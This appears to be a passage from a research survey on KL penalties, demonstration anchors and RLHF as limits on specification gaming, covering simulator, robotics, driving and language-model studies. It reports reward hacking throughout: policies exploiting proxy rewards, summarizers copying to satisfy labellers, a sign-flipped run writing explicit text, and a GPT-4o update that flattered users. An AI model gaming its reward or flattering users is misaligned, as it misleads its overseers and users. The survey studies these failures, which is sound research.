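Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this with four states. For a broad class of action penalties, including KL, they construct a case in which a policy beats the base policy on the penalized objective but has lower true reward. The same effect appears in a realistic setting, their glucose simulator, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each dose stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

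In Laidlaw and colleagues' fifth environment, a language model answers a prompt and a larger reward model supplies the true reward. Each answer counts as one action, so KL penalties on actions and on states are identical. The best KL penalty gave a true reward of 16.81, against 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. However, one of the five seeds still gamed the proxy reward. Its answers beat the base policy's in only 12% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, although the true reward varied little between seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

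### Tuning on the true reward

The figures above use whichever of up to 14 coefficients gave the highest true reward. A designer outside the laboratory could not identify that coefficient, and choosing by proxy reward would generally favour the weakest penalty, where gaming is worst. The full results for the KL penalty on actions show how much the choice of coefficient matters.

| Simulator | Weakest penalty | Best penalty | Strongest penalty | Coefficients that beat the base policy |
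|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −56.20 | −1.33 | −2.11 | 6 of 13 |
| Pandemic | −21.23 | −12.20 | −12.33 | 1 of 14 |
| Glucose | −598.4 | −73.4 | −88.6 | None of 14 |
| Tomatoes | 2.52 | 6.33 | 6.13 | 11 of 14 |

The true reward can collapse just below the best coefficient. In the traffic environment, it fell from −1.33 at the best coefficient to −45.72 at the next weaker setting, which was 2.5 times smaller. Every stronger setting beat the base policy, even at 40 times the best coefficient. Too strong a penalty did much less harm in traffic than too weak a one, so a cautious designer might have done reasonably well there without seeing the true reward.

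A simple rule supports that reading. The designer can measure the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and set the coefficient to about three times that value. The nearest coefficients tested give −1.52 in traffic, −12.35 in the pandemic, −82.1 in glucose and 6.21 with the tomatoes, which amounts to two gains and two losses of at most 13%. But the factor of three comes from inspecting these same results, so it would need a test in simulators that weren't used to choose it.

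Tuning on the true reward can also select an unreliable setting. In traffic, the KL penalty on visited states reached its median of −1.34 at the setting, mentioned earlier, where results varied wildly between seeds. A coefficient 2.5 times larger gave a median of −1.47 and a standard deviation of only 0.20. Almost any designer would prefer the larger coefficient, but choosing by the median alone selects the smaller one.

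Laidlaw and colleagues recommend setting the coefficient of the chi-squared penalty on visited states to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward there. Estimating r requires some measurements of the true reward, but the designer can avoid this by using σ as the coefficient, which is always large enough. In theory, this guarantees that the policy does no worse than the base policy. In their experiments, policies trained with coefficient σ beat the base policy in three of four simulators. The simulator in which they failed depended on whether the penalty counted states alone or states together with actions. With actions included, the glucose result was −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. The guarantee assumes exact optimization and an exact penalty, but both were only approximate in training.

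### Hand-made hacks and trusted base policies

The design also favours the penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues chose training settings so that the unpenalized policy would game. A test of whether penalties prevent gaming needs such settings, but its results can't show how often a penalty is needed. In four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew, so a penalty could only have hurt performance there.

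The base policies also almost never use these hacks. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so a policy that does is easy to recognize as unusual. A penalty would discourage hacks less if the base policy already gamed occasionally, as in the earlier case where 1% of its outputs are hacks. The base policies were also competent, and in the tomato garden the researchers needed the true reward to build one. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the base policy is poor or its quality is unknown.

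### A robot planner with a KL penalty built in

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) use proxies learned from preferences instead of hand-made hacks. Crowd workers, the two authors, and a simulated judge that makes mistakes each compared pairs of recorded clips, and small networks were trained on these comparisons. A robot controller then searched for actions that the network scored highly. Bakshi and Bose measured the true reward separately and kept it out of the planner, except in a control experiment.

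The controller uses a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Its base policy is a network cloned from recorded behaviour. At each step, the controller takes the plan that the cloned policy would follow for the next 20 steps and makes 256 noisy copies of it. It simulates each copy, adds up the proxy reward, and averages the copies with weights that favour the high scorers:

wᵢ ∝ exp(Ĵᵢ/λ)

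Ĵᵢ is the proxy reward of plan i and λ is the temperature. The controller executes the first action of the averaged plan and then repeats the process. The weights follow the formula for a KL-regularized policy, with equal weights as the starting point and λ in place of β. At a very high temperature all 256 plans count equally, and as λ approaches zero the controller picks the highest-scoring plan, which is best-of-256 sampling.

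The table gives the average true reward on simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah a robot runs, in Hopper a robot hops, and the other two tasks use a robot arm. The last column is the control, in which the planner searched hard on the true reward.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search (λ = 3) | Hard search (λ = 0.01) | Hard search on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
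| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Open a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Lowering the temperature reduced the true reward in every row. With human labels, hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10. In the control, the same search on the true reward beat the cloned policy everywhere except Hopper, so the learned proxy caused the failures in most cases. In Hopper, the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and misses falls that happen later.

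A higher temperature limited the damage without producing a clear gain. Gentle search beat the cloned policy only on HalfCheetah, and by less than the uncertainty in the cloned policy's score. On the drawer task with simulated labels and on the plate task, the true reward fell as soon as the planner moved away from equal weights, so no temperature would have helped. More labels sometimes helped, and with 2,000 simulated labels, hard search on the drawer task reached 948. On a window-opening task, search helped with every number of labels tried.

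With 256 plans at each step, no plan can become more than 256 times likelier than under equal weights, which caps the planner's KL divergence at about 5.5 nats. But the planner makes 150 choices in each run of the arm, and small departures add up, as they do for a quantilizer that chooses repeatedly. In one recorded run with simulated labels, the planner lifted the hand into a part of the workspace that the training data never covered.

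The drawer result with simulated labels is specification gaming in the strict sense, because the proxy reward of the executed run rose sharply as the true reward fell. On the plate and with human labels, both rewards fell, which doesn't fit that definition. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the planner repeatedly choosing plans that look good in advance but fail when executed.

Accuracy on comparisons held back from training, the usual check on a learned reward, did not reveal which networks would be bad for planning. The network trained on human labels had the highest accuracy, 97%, but gave the worst planning results. Planning results depended on how well a network ranked the planner's own candidate plans. The drawer network trained on 500 simulated labels got 88% of held-back comparisons right, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward.

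Bakshi and Bose therefore set the temperature from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. They compared the network's ranking of each pair with the correct one and allowed less search when the two disagreed more often. This was the safest of the remedies they tried, but it still scored below the cloned policy, with 840 against 898 on the drawer with simulated labels and 959 against 1,111 on the plate. It used chi-squared weights rather than exponential ones. Their best result on the drawer, 975, came from using half of the 500 labels on the planner's own behaviour and penalizing plans on which five networks disagreed.

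The correct rankings of those 100 pairs came from the true reward, so tuning still required some access to it. Bakshi and Bose also tried human rankings, with the network trained on one author's labels. When the same author ranked the pairs, the controller relied too heavily on the network and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, the controller hardly searched and opened it in all 10. This evidence is thin, with only two people, two tasks with human labels and 10 runs in most settings, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Bakshi and Bose also used Claude, an AI model, for the code, derivations and writing, and say that they reviewed all of it.

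## What does anchoring to human demonstrations achieve in games, driving and robotics?

Anchoring a policy to human demonstrations mainly helps it learn tasks it would rarely solve by trial and error, and helps it share the road with human drivers. The evidence that it reduces specification gaming is much weaker, and none of the game, driving or robotics studies counted gaming directly. The studies of games and robot hands measured success at the task itself, and the unanchored agents failed by learning too little. The driving studies used rewards that leave out most of what makes driving acceptable, and the anchored policies did drive more like people.

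### How demonstrations enter training

Training starts, as with Carey's quantilizers, by cloning human behaviour. The designer freezes the cloned policy, called the anchor, and uses it as the base policy for a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, subtract the penalty from the reward at every step:

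r(o, a) − λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

Here o is the agent's observation, a is its action, τ is the anchor, π is the policy in training, and λ has the same role as β. The penalty applies in every situation the policy reaches, including ones no person demonstrated, where the anchor can only extrapolate.

Some designers use the imitation policy only as a starting point, so nothing stops reinforcement learning from moving away from it. Others add a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the actions in a fixed set of demonstrations. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Imitation Is Not Enough* that such a policy relies mainly on the reward in situations outside the recordings. The recorded actions therefore do little to discourage a hack that takes the agent into situations that no demonstrator encountered.

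The order of the two policies inside the KL term also matters. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), becomes very large when the policy often does something that the anchor, π₀, almost never does. Cornelisse and Vinitsky put the anchor first, as do the Minecraft study and the later driving study described below. Suppose the anchor takes some action once in a million steps, while the policy takes it half the time and otherwise copies the anchor. The divergence is 6.2 nats in the usual order and 0.7 nats with the anchor first, and the second figure stays at 0.7 however rarely the anchor takes the action. Putting the anchor first heavily penalizes a policy that stops doing things people often do. This keeps human skills available during learning but protects only weakly against a hack that is rare under the anchor.

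### Exploration in StarCraft and Minecraft

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a system that ranked above 99.8% of human players of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games. It then played against versions of itself. It received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy.

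To measure what the human data contributed, they trained simplified versions on a single map with one of the game's three races. The table gives the Elo ratings of these versions, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about 91% of games.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
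| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus a reward for following a strategy from a human game | 1,540 |

Further training from the imitation policy gained only 84 rating points over imitation alone. Adding the KL penalty gained another 380, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without it. The agent trained with no human data rated below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which rated 418. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the benefit of human data to exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it tries air units, and random exploration would almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make air units useful.

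This comparison can't show whether the penalty reduces gaming, because the reward was the match result, which is what the designers wanted. There is one hint in the paper that human data might help. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map and, outside its camera view, aim more accurately than people can. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the human data. Their evidence is a professional player's assessment, so it does not show what an unanchored agent would have done.

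In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then trained it further on videos of the first few minutes of play. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20. The agent earned a reward for each item on the way, and rewarding intermediate steps leaves more room for gaming.

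The agent with the KL penalty reached a reward of about 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 57%, 15% and 12% for human players. The agent without the penalty stalled after 100,000 games. It collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, worth at most 4 points in total, all of which the imitation policy could already obtain. Baker and colleagues think it forgot skills before it could use them. For example, the imitation policy was trained on recordings of people smelting iron, but the agent earns nothing from smelting until it has mastered many earlier steps.

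Each result comes from a single training run, and the run without the penalty used a learning rate about a seventh as large, because at the normal rate that agent did not even learn to collect logs. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore be that it keeps training stable at a higher learning rate.

Baker and colleagues tried to prevent one kind of gaming by limiting how many planks and logs earned reward, and by scaling the rewards so that the agent would not gather planks instead of making a crafting table. They also warned that the reward could mislead the agent, because the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down, which leaves behind the crafting table needed for the next tool. But the unanchored agent scored low on the proxy reward, so its failure was not gaming.

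They also reduced the penalty during training, so that the agent could eventually maximize the reward even if that took it far from human behaviour. The penalty's coefficient started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 training iterations, ending near 0.027. This schedule makes sense for exploration but not for a safeguard, because the penalty is weakest at the end of training, when the policy is most capable. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) also reports that the KL penalty was important when fine-tuning a version of the same network for other Minecraft tasks, and its designers reduced the penalty during training too.

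Reinforcement learning may also have weakened some of the agent's broader abilities. On a wider set of Minecraft tasks in *GROOT* (2023), the imitation version of the network did better than the version trained with reinforcement learning. *GROOT* attributes this to the imitation version's training videos, which favour exploration. The comparison does not measure gaming, because those tasks were not part of the reward.

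### Faster learning for robot hands

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball to a target, turn a pen to a given orientation, unlatch and open a door, and hammer in a nail. They gathered 25 demonstrations for each of the four tasks. People recorded most of them in virtual reality with a motion-capture glove, but turning the pen was too hard without a sense of touch, so those 25 came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

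The demonstration-augmented policy gradient method first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then improves it by reinforcement learning with an extra loss term that favours the demonstrated actions. This term is computed on a fixed dataset, so it applies only in states that the demonstrators visited. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) explains that the term's weight decays to zero during training, so by the end the policy is optimized for the reward alone.

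Without demonstrations, existing algorithms could solve the tasks, but only after a lot of manual work on the reward and far more practice than a real robot could manage. Their strategies were also odd and broke easily when conditions changed. With demonstrations, the hand learned within the equivalent of a few hours of real robot time, moved more naturally and coped better with variation. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up on physical robot hands, also reports that demonstrations sped up learning.

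These studies measured practice time, success, robustness and style of movement. Success meant, for example, that the whole nail was in the board, which is difficult to game. Demonstrations may still reduce gaming indirectly, because designers without them often have to add shaping rewards, a common source of flawed proxies. A reward of this kind led the boat in CoastRunners to circle. Rajeswaran and colleagues did not test whether demonstrations reduce gaming in this way.

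### Coordination with human drivers

Of the three areas, specification gaming is most plausible in driving, because designers can easily reward reaching a destination without a crash but cannot easily write down everything else people expect of a driver.

#### Waymo's combination of imitation and reward

Lu and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Waymo, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their combined method maximizes a reward plus a term for imitating the recorded driving. The reward only penalizes getting within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and doesn't reward progress. They ranked test scenarios by a separate model's estimate of how likely a collision or near miss was. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenarios, averaged over three seeds. A failure is a collision or a departure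 from the road.

| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenarios, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the better imitation policy and 40% less often than reinforcement learning alone. But over all scenarios, the better imitation policy failed slightly less often than the combined policy and covered more distance. The policies were therefore not compared at equal task performance, which matters because a car that covers less distance has fewer chances to crash.

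The policy trained by reinforcement learning alone covered only 71% of the human distance, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly. Poor driving explains this better than gaming. The short distance looks a little like gaming because the reward didn't include progress, but the policy also had the most failures over all scenarios, which the reward penalizes. Repairing the proxy helped even with imitation already in place: when Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress to the combined method, the car covered much more distance without becoming much less safe.

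#### A penalty with 30 minutes of human data

Cornelisse and Vinitsky used a simpler reward, worth 1 for getting within two metres of a goal and 0 otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. They deliberately left safe distances and traffic rules out of the reward and relied on the anchor, which came from 30 minutes of recorded driving, to supply them. They trained one policy with the penalty and one without, both by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars. The table shows both policies' results in 10,000 unseen scenes, first among copies of themselves and then as one car among recorded human drivers.

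| Policy | Reached goal, with copies | Collided, with copies | Reached goal, with human recordings | Collided, with human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor (cloning only) | 49% | 14% | 44% | 14% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 86% | 9% | 67% | 27% |
| Self-play with penalty | 87% | 6% | 76% | 15% |

When driving among copies of themselves, the two self-play policies reached their goals almost equally often. Among recorded human drivers, the penalty cut collisions nearly in half, although the penalized policy left the road more often (9.3% against 7.0%). It also stayed closer to the routes people took. In the training scenes, its average deviation was 0.54, compared with 1.32 without the penalty and 0.31 for the anchor, but its goal rate was about one percentage point lower than without the penalty.

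The proxy reward was certainly incomplete, but the unpenalized policy failed mainly because it had learned to drive among cars that behaved as it did and did not generalize to new partners. That problem would occur even with a perfect reward. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can make up for the missing parts of the reward.

#### The 2026 follow-up, at equal scores

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with far more practice, about 20 billion simulated steps. They added a reward of −1 for crashing or leaving the road, and varied the amount of human data behind the anchor. The scores in the table are the share of runs against recorded human traffic in which the car reached its goal without crashing or leaving the road.

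| Anchor's human data | Score | Collisions where the policy was at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 0.967 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 0.941 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.973 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.976 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The 30-minute anchor allows a comparison at equal task performance, which most studies of soft optimization lack. The anchored policy scored practically the same as the unanchored one and caused a third as many collisions, but it left the road about twice as often, so part of the gain came from replacing one failure with another. With only 10 minutes of data, the anchor lowered the score, which shows that a poor base policy can hurt performance.

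The anchored policy's collisions were also milder. In 2.0% of them, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 23.3% for the unanchored policy. These percentages don't fit the reported totals of 62 at-fault collisions for the anchored policy and 213 for the unanchored one. They would fit one severe collision out of 51 and 20 out of 86, so the drop appears large but its exact size is uncertain.

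The clearest sign of gaming in this study is speed. Standard reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, so a policy gets more reward by arriving sooner, whereas people try to arrive on time. The unanchored policy finished its runs in 38 steps (3.8 seconds) on average, and the anchored policy took 64 steps. Along the direction of travel, the unanchored car was on average 13.3 metres from where the human driver had been, compared with 5.6 metres for the anchored car. Stopping the unanchored policy's training early would not have had the same effect as anchoring, because training began from random behaviour and an early version would have driven badly and no more like a human.

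Cornelisse and colleagues describe two other recent systems that deal with the same gap in the reward differently. The designers of GIGAFLOW (2025) tuned nine reward terms by hand to get natural driving from self-play. SPACeR (2025) uses a KL penalty toward a much larger imitation model trained on 500,000 recorded scenes. Pedestrians and cyclists followed human recordings during SPACeR's training, so it is hard to separate the anchor's effect from the effect of those recordings.

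#### What recorded traffic can measure

In all three driving studies, the other cars replay their recorded paths and cannot react, so a policy that drives at a different pace from the original human driver may be hit by a car that would have braked in reality. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of their combined policy by cause, and in 15 of them a recorded car ran into the policy's car because the policy's car was not where the human had been. The better imitation policy had 6 such collisions among its 40 failures. Tests against recordings therefore favour human-like policies to some extent, whether or not they drive more safely. Cornelisse and colleagues partly correct for this by counting only collisions that the policy caused.

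Measures of human-likeness have a related weakness, because the penalty itself rewards closeness to human behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent trained only to reach its destination safely might drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Their collision and realism scores would register such driving only indirectly. Counting those manoeuvres for anchored and unanchored policies with equal scores would test for gaming more directly.

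## What did the first RLHF experiments show about KL penalties?

The first RLHF experiments on language models, in 2019 and 2020, showed that a KL penalty helps keep a model's text fluent, and that people like the text less when the penalty is too weak. They also showed that a fluent model can still do the wrong thing, because its labellers reward something the designers did not want or the reward has a bug. These experiments used models far smaller than today's.

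### The pretrained model as an anchor

The penalty came to language models partly from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network trained to predict the next note of a melody. Melodies from such networks tend to wander, so the researchers added a reward for following rules of music theory. Others had already improved text generators with reinforcement learning, but the training overwrote the pretrained model. That is a problem when the reward is incomplete, and no set of rules fully captures what makes a melody pleasing. Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalized KL divergence from it.

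They also tried a simpler use of the frozen copy, which adds the log-probability it gives each note to the reward. Writing out the KL term shows what this version lacks:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π₀(x)] − E[log π(x)]

The first term rewards resemblance to the frozen copy, and the second rewards randomness. With only the first term, the best policy always plays the same note in a given situation. Carey later pointed out the same weakness in weighted sums of reward and resemblance.

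Listeners found the melodies from *Sequence Tutor* significantly more pleasing than the pretrained network's. Jaques and different colleagues then applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). The chatbots learned from recorded conversations, with a reward based on signs that people had responded well. With the penalty, they wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful, and people rated them significantly higher than the baselines. As in the test of quantile-filtered imitation, though, the baselines may have done badly because of estimation errors rather than gaming.

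### GPT-2 and its labellers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined the KL penalty with a reward model trained to predict which of four samples human labellers would choose as best. They used the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In two tasks, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book, either in a positive mood or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts.

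The KL penalty was meant to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy near text on which the reward model's scores were reliable. In the book tasks it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only the style and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

In the first RLHF experiments, a policy trained without a KL penalty wrote gibberish that a classifier rated 99.97% positive. The classifier, which scores how positive a product review sounds, replaced the human labellers. The policy gave almost the same string of words, including "easily easily easily", in reply to unrelated passages. Adding a bonus for randomness did not make the text readable.

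Runs with the same KL coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the book tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% at each update. The target was 10 nats for positive mood and 6 for description. This works much like a KL budget, except that it steers the divergence toward the target instead of only keeping it below a limit. After training on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained models' continuations to GPT-2's 88% of the time for mood and 86% for description.

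The first RLHF experiments on summarization used a fixed KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. The reward was scaled to a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, so even 0.1 is a weak penalty. If one summary scores one standard deviation above another, the optimal KL-regularized policy at β = 0.1 multiplies their probability ratio by e^10, or about 22,000, in favor of the higher-scoring summary.

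#### Copying as a way to please labellers

The summarization policies, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly learned to copy. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labellers still preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, and Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying because the policies were mostly copying. Copying just the first three sentences of the source beat the trained policy in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

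Labellers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is quick to check. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes their shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers themselves thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better. Labelling continued during training, with answers due in about 30 minutes, and under those conditions the researchers failed to notice and penalize the shortcut.

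This copying is only partly gaming, because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 6 on each for GPT-2 without fine-tuning. But the policy had learned to satisfy the labellers' shortcut for judging summaries instead of the researchers' idea of a good summary. Even a reward model that predicted the labellers' judgments perfectly would have had this flaw.

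The KL penalty could do little to limit copying, because GPT-2 already copied 3.7% of its sentences on Reddit and 8.3% on news. Raising the chance of copying from 3.7% to 71% in a one-sentence summary takes a KL divergence of as little as 1.75 nats. At β = 0.03, the penalty for that is about 0.05 standard deviations of reward.

A much later case had a similar cause. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards and made the model flatter its users. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, but expert testers felt something was off.

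### A fluent model with a flipped reward

In one of the 2019 training runs, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text that the reward model scored lowest. Ziegler and colleagues say this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for the penalty, which kept pulling the policy toward natural language.

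The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggest giving every labeller a way to halt a training run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

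The KL penalty kept the text fluent here but did not make it match the researchers' intent. This is because a policy that writes only one kind of text can have a KL divergence from the base policy as low as ln(1/p), where p is the probability of that kind of text under the base policy. At 10 nats, the target for the positive-mood task, that kind of text can be as rare as 1 in 22,000 samples from the base policy. The base policy had learned from web pages and novels, so it probably wrote explicit passages more often than that.

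The penalty may even have made this failure worse. Without it, the run would probably have produced gibberish, which is useless but fairly harmless and easy to recognize. Ziegler and colleagues describe the episode in one paragraph, with no measurements or control run, so it is only anecdotal evidence.

### Human preference as the penalty weakens

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with more reliable human judgments. They trained the labellers, stayed in close contact with them and collected comparisons in large batches between training runs. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, adds that about 80 contractors were paid by the hour, not per summary, so they had less reason to rush. When choosing between two summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers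 agreed with each other 73% of the time. In 2019, when choosing the best of four, labellers had agreed with researchers or with each other only 38% to 46% of the time, while researchers had agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

The base policy was also better suited to the task. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries, so the KL penalty kept the policy close to a model that imitated people. With β = 0.05, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times larger that only imitated them won 43%. Human judges therefore clearly preferred optimization to imitation, a result that was rare in the simulator studies. Part of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the optimized and imitation-only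 models.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested for overoptimization by training policies against an earlier version of its reward model with a range of KL coefficients. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Under light optimization, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened further, human preference fell short of what the reward model predicted and then declined. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with summaries that people liked less.

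The amount of optimization was sensitive to the KL coefficient β. Three policies trained against that reward model with β = 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 reached KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the base policy, so halving the coefficient increased the divergence fivefold. The divergence also differed with model size. The final policies both used β = 0.05, but the one with 1.3 billion parameters ended at 18 nats and the one with 6.7 billion ended at 14.

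#### What an over-optimized summary looked like

The samples that Stiennon and colleagues published come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the base policy. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes), so the divergence averaged at least 5 nats per token, and a typical token was about 180 times more likely than under the base policy. At 19 nats, a typical token in a full-length summary would be only about 1.5 times more likely.

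They call these summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though still true to the rough gist of the post. The policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics describes a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby. Other samples repeat the same misspelling, strings of question marks and abusive phrase, and nearly all end by begging for help.

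That ending probably came from a quirk in the reward model. About two thirds of the posts came from relationship forums, where people often ask for advice. Stiennon and colleagues tested their finished reward models on a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries, the smaller reward model preferred the altered version about 66% of the time, and the larger one about 26%. A strong penalty leaves the policy little room to exploit such a quirk, but at a KL divergence of 250 nats the policy can add the question to almost every summary.

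### Why the curve has few points

Because people judged these summaries, the decline does not depend on how well another model imitates human judgment. But every point on such a curve needs its own reinforcement learning run and its own set of human comparisons. Distinguishing a 60% preference rate from a 65% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 750 comparisons per policy, without accounting for variation between training runs. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model once took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the training comparisons took thousands of labeller hours.

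Ziegler and colleagues noted that results varied considerably from run to run and that repeating runs with human labels was expensive. In their study, a Reddit policy trained on 60,000 comparisons beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they attributed to noise. The 2020 curve also comes from few runs. It is good evidence that human preference eventually falls, since the summaries at the far end are plainly bad, but weaker evidence about which coefficient is best.

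Cost also limited the tests against other methods. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford as much labeller time for writing high-quality demonstrations as for comparing outputs, so their imitation baseline may be weaker than it could have been. Only the strength of the penalty varies along their curve, so it can't show whether stopping training early would have worked as well.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced the 2020 project with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main result was about model size, not the decline under heavy optimization: they confirmed that larger models gain more from RLHF. Gao and colleagues (2022) had already replaced the human judges with a gold reward model to trace that decline at many more points.

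## How well does a gold reward model stand in for human preference?

Gold reward models reproduce the broad pattern that human judgments show, in which quality rises and then falls as a policy optimizes a proxy. They are much less reliable as measures of how good the outputs are, and they can miss flaws that the proxy also misses. Researchers have rarely checked gold scores against human judgments, and most of the checks are small.

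### How the design works

Gao and colleagues followed the usual RLHF process but put a network in the place of the people who compare outputs. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that used human comparisons to teach language models to follow instructions. The experiment had four steps:

1. The base policy, a language model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
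2. The gold model scored both responses in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these pairs. The other 10,000 tested how well they had learned.
4. The researchers optimized a policy against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and used the gold model to score its outputs.

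Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully. The difference in size imitates that gap.

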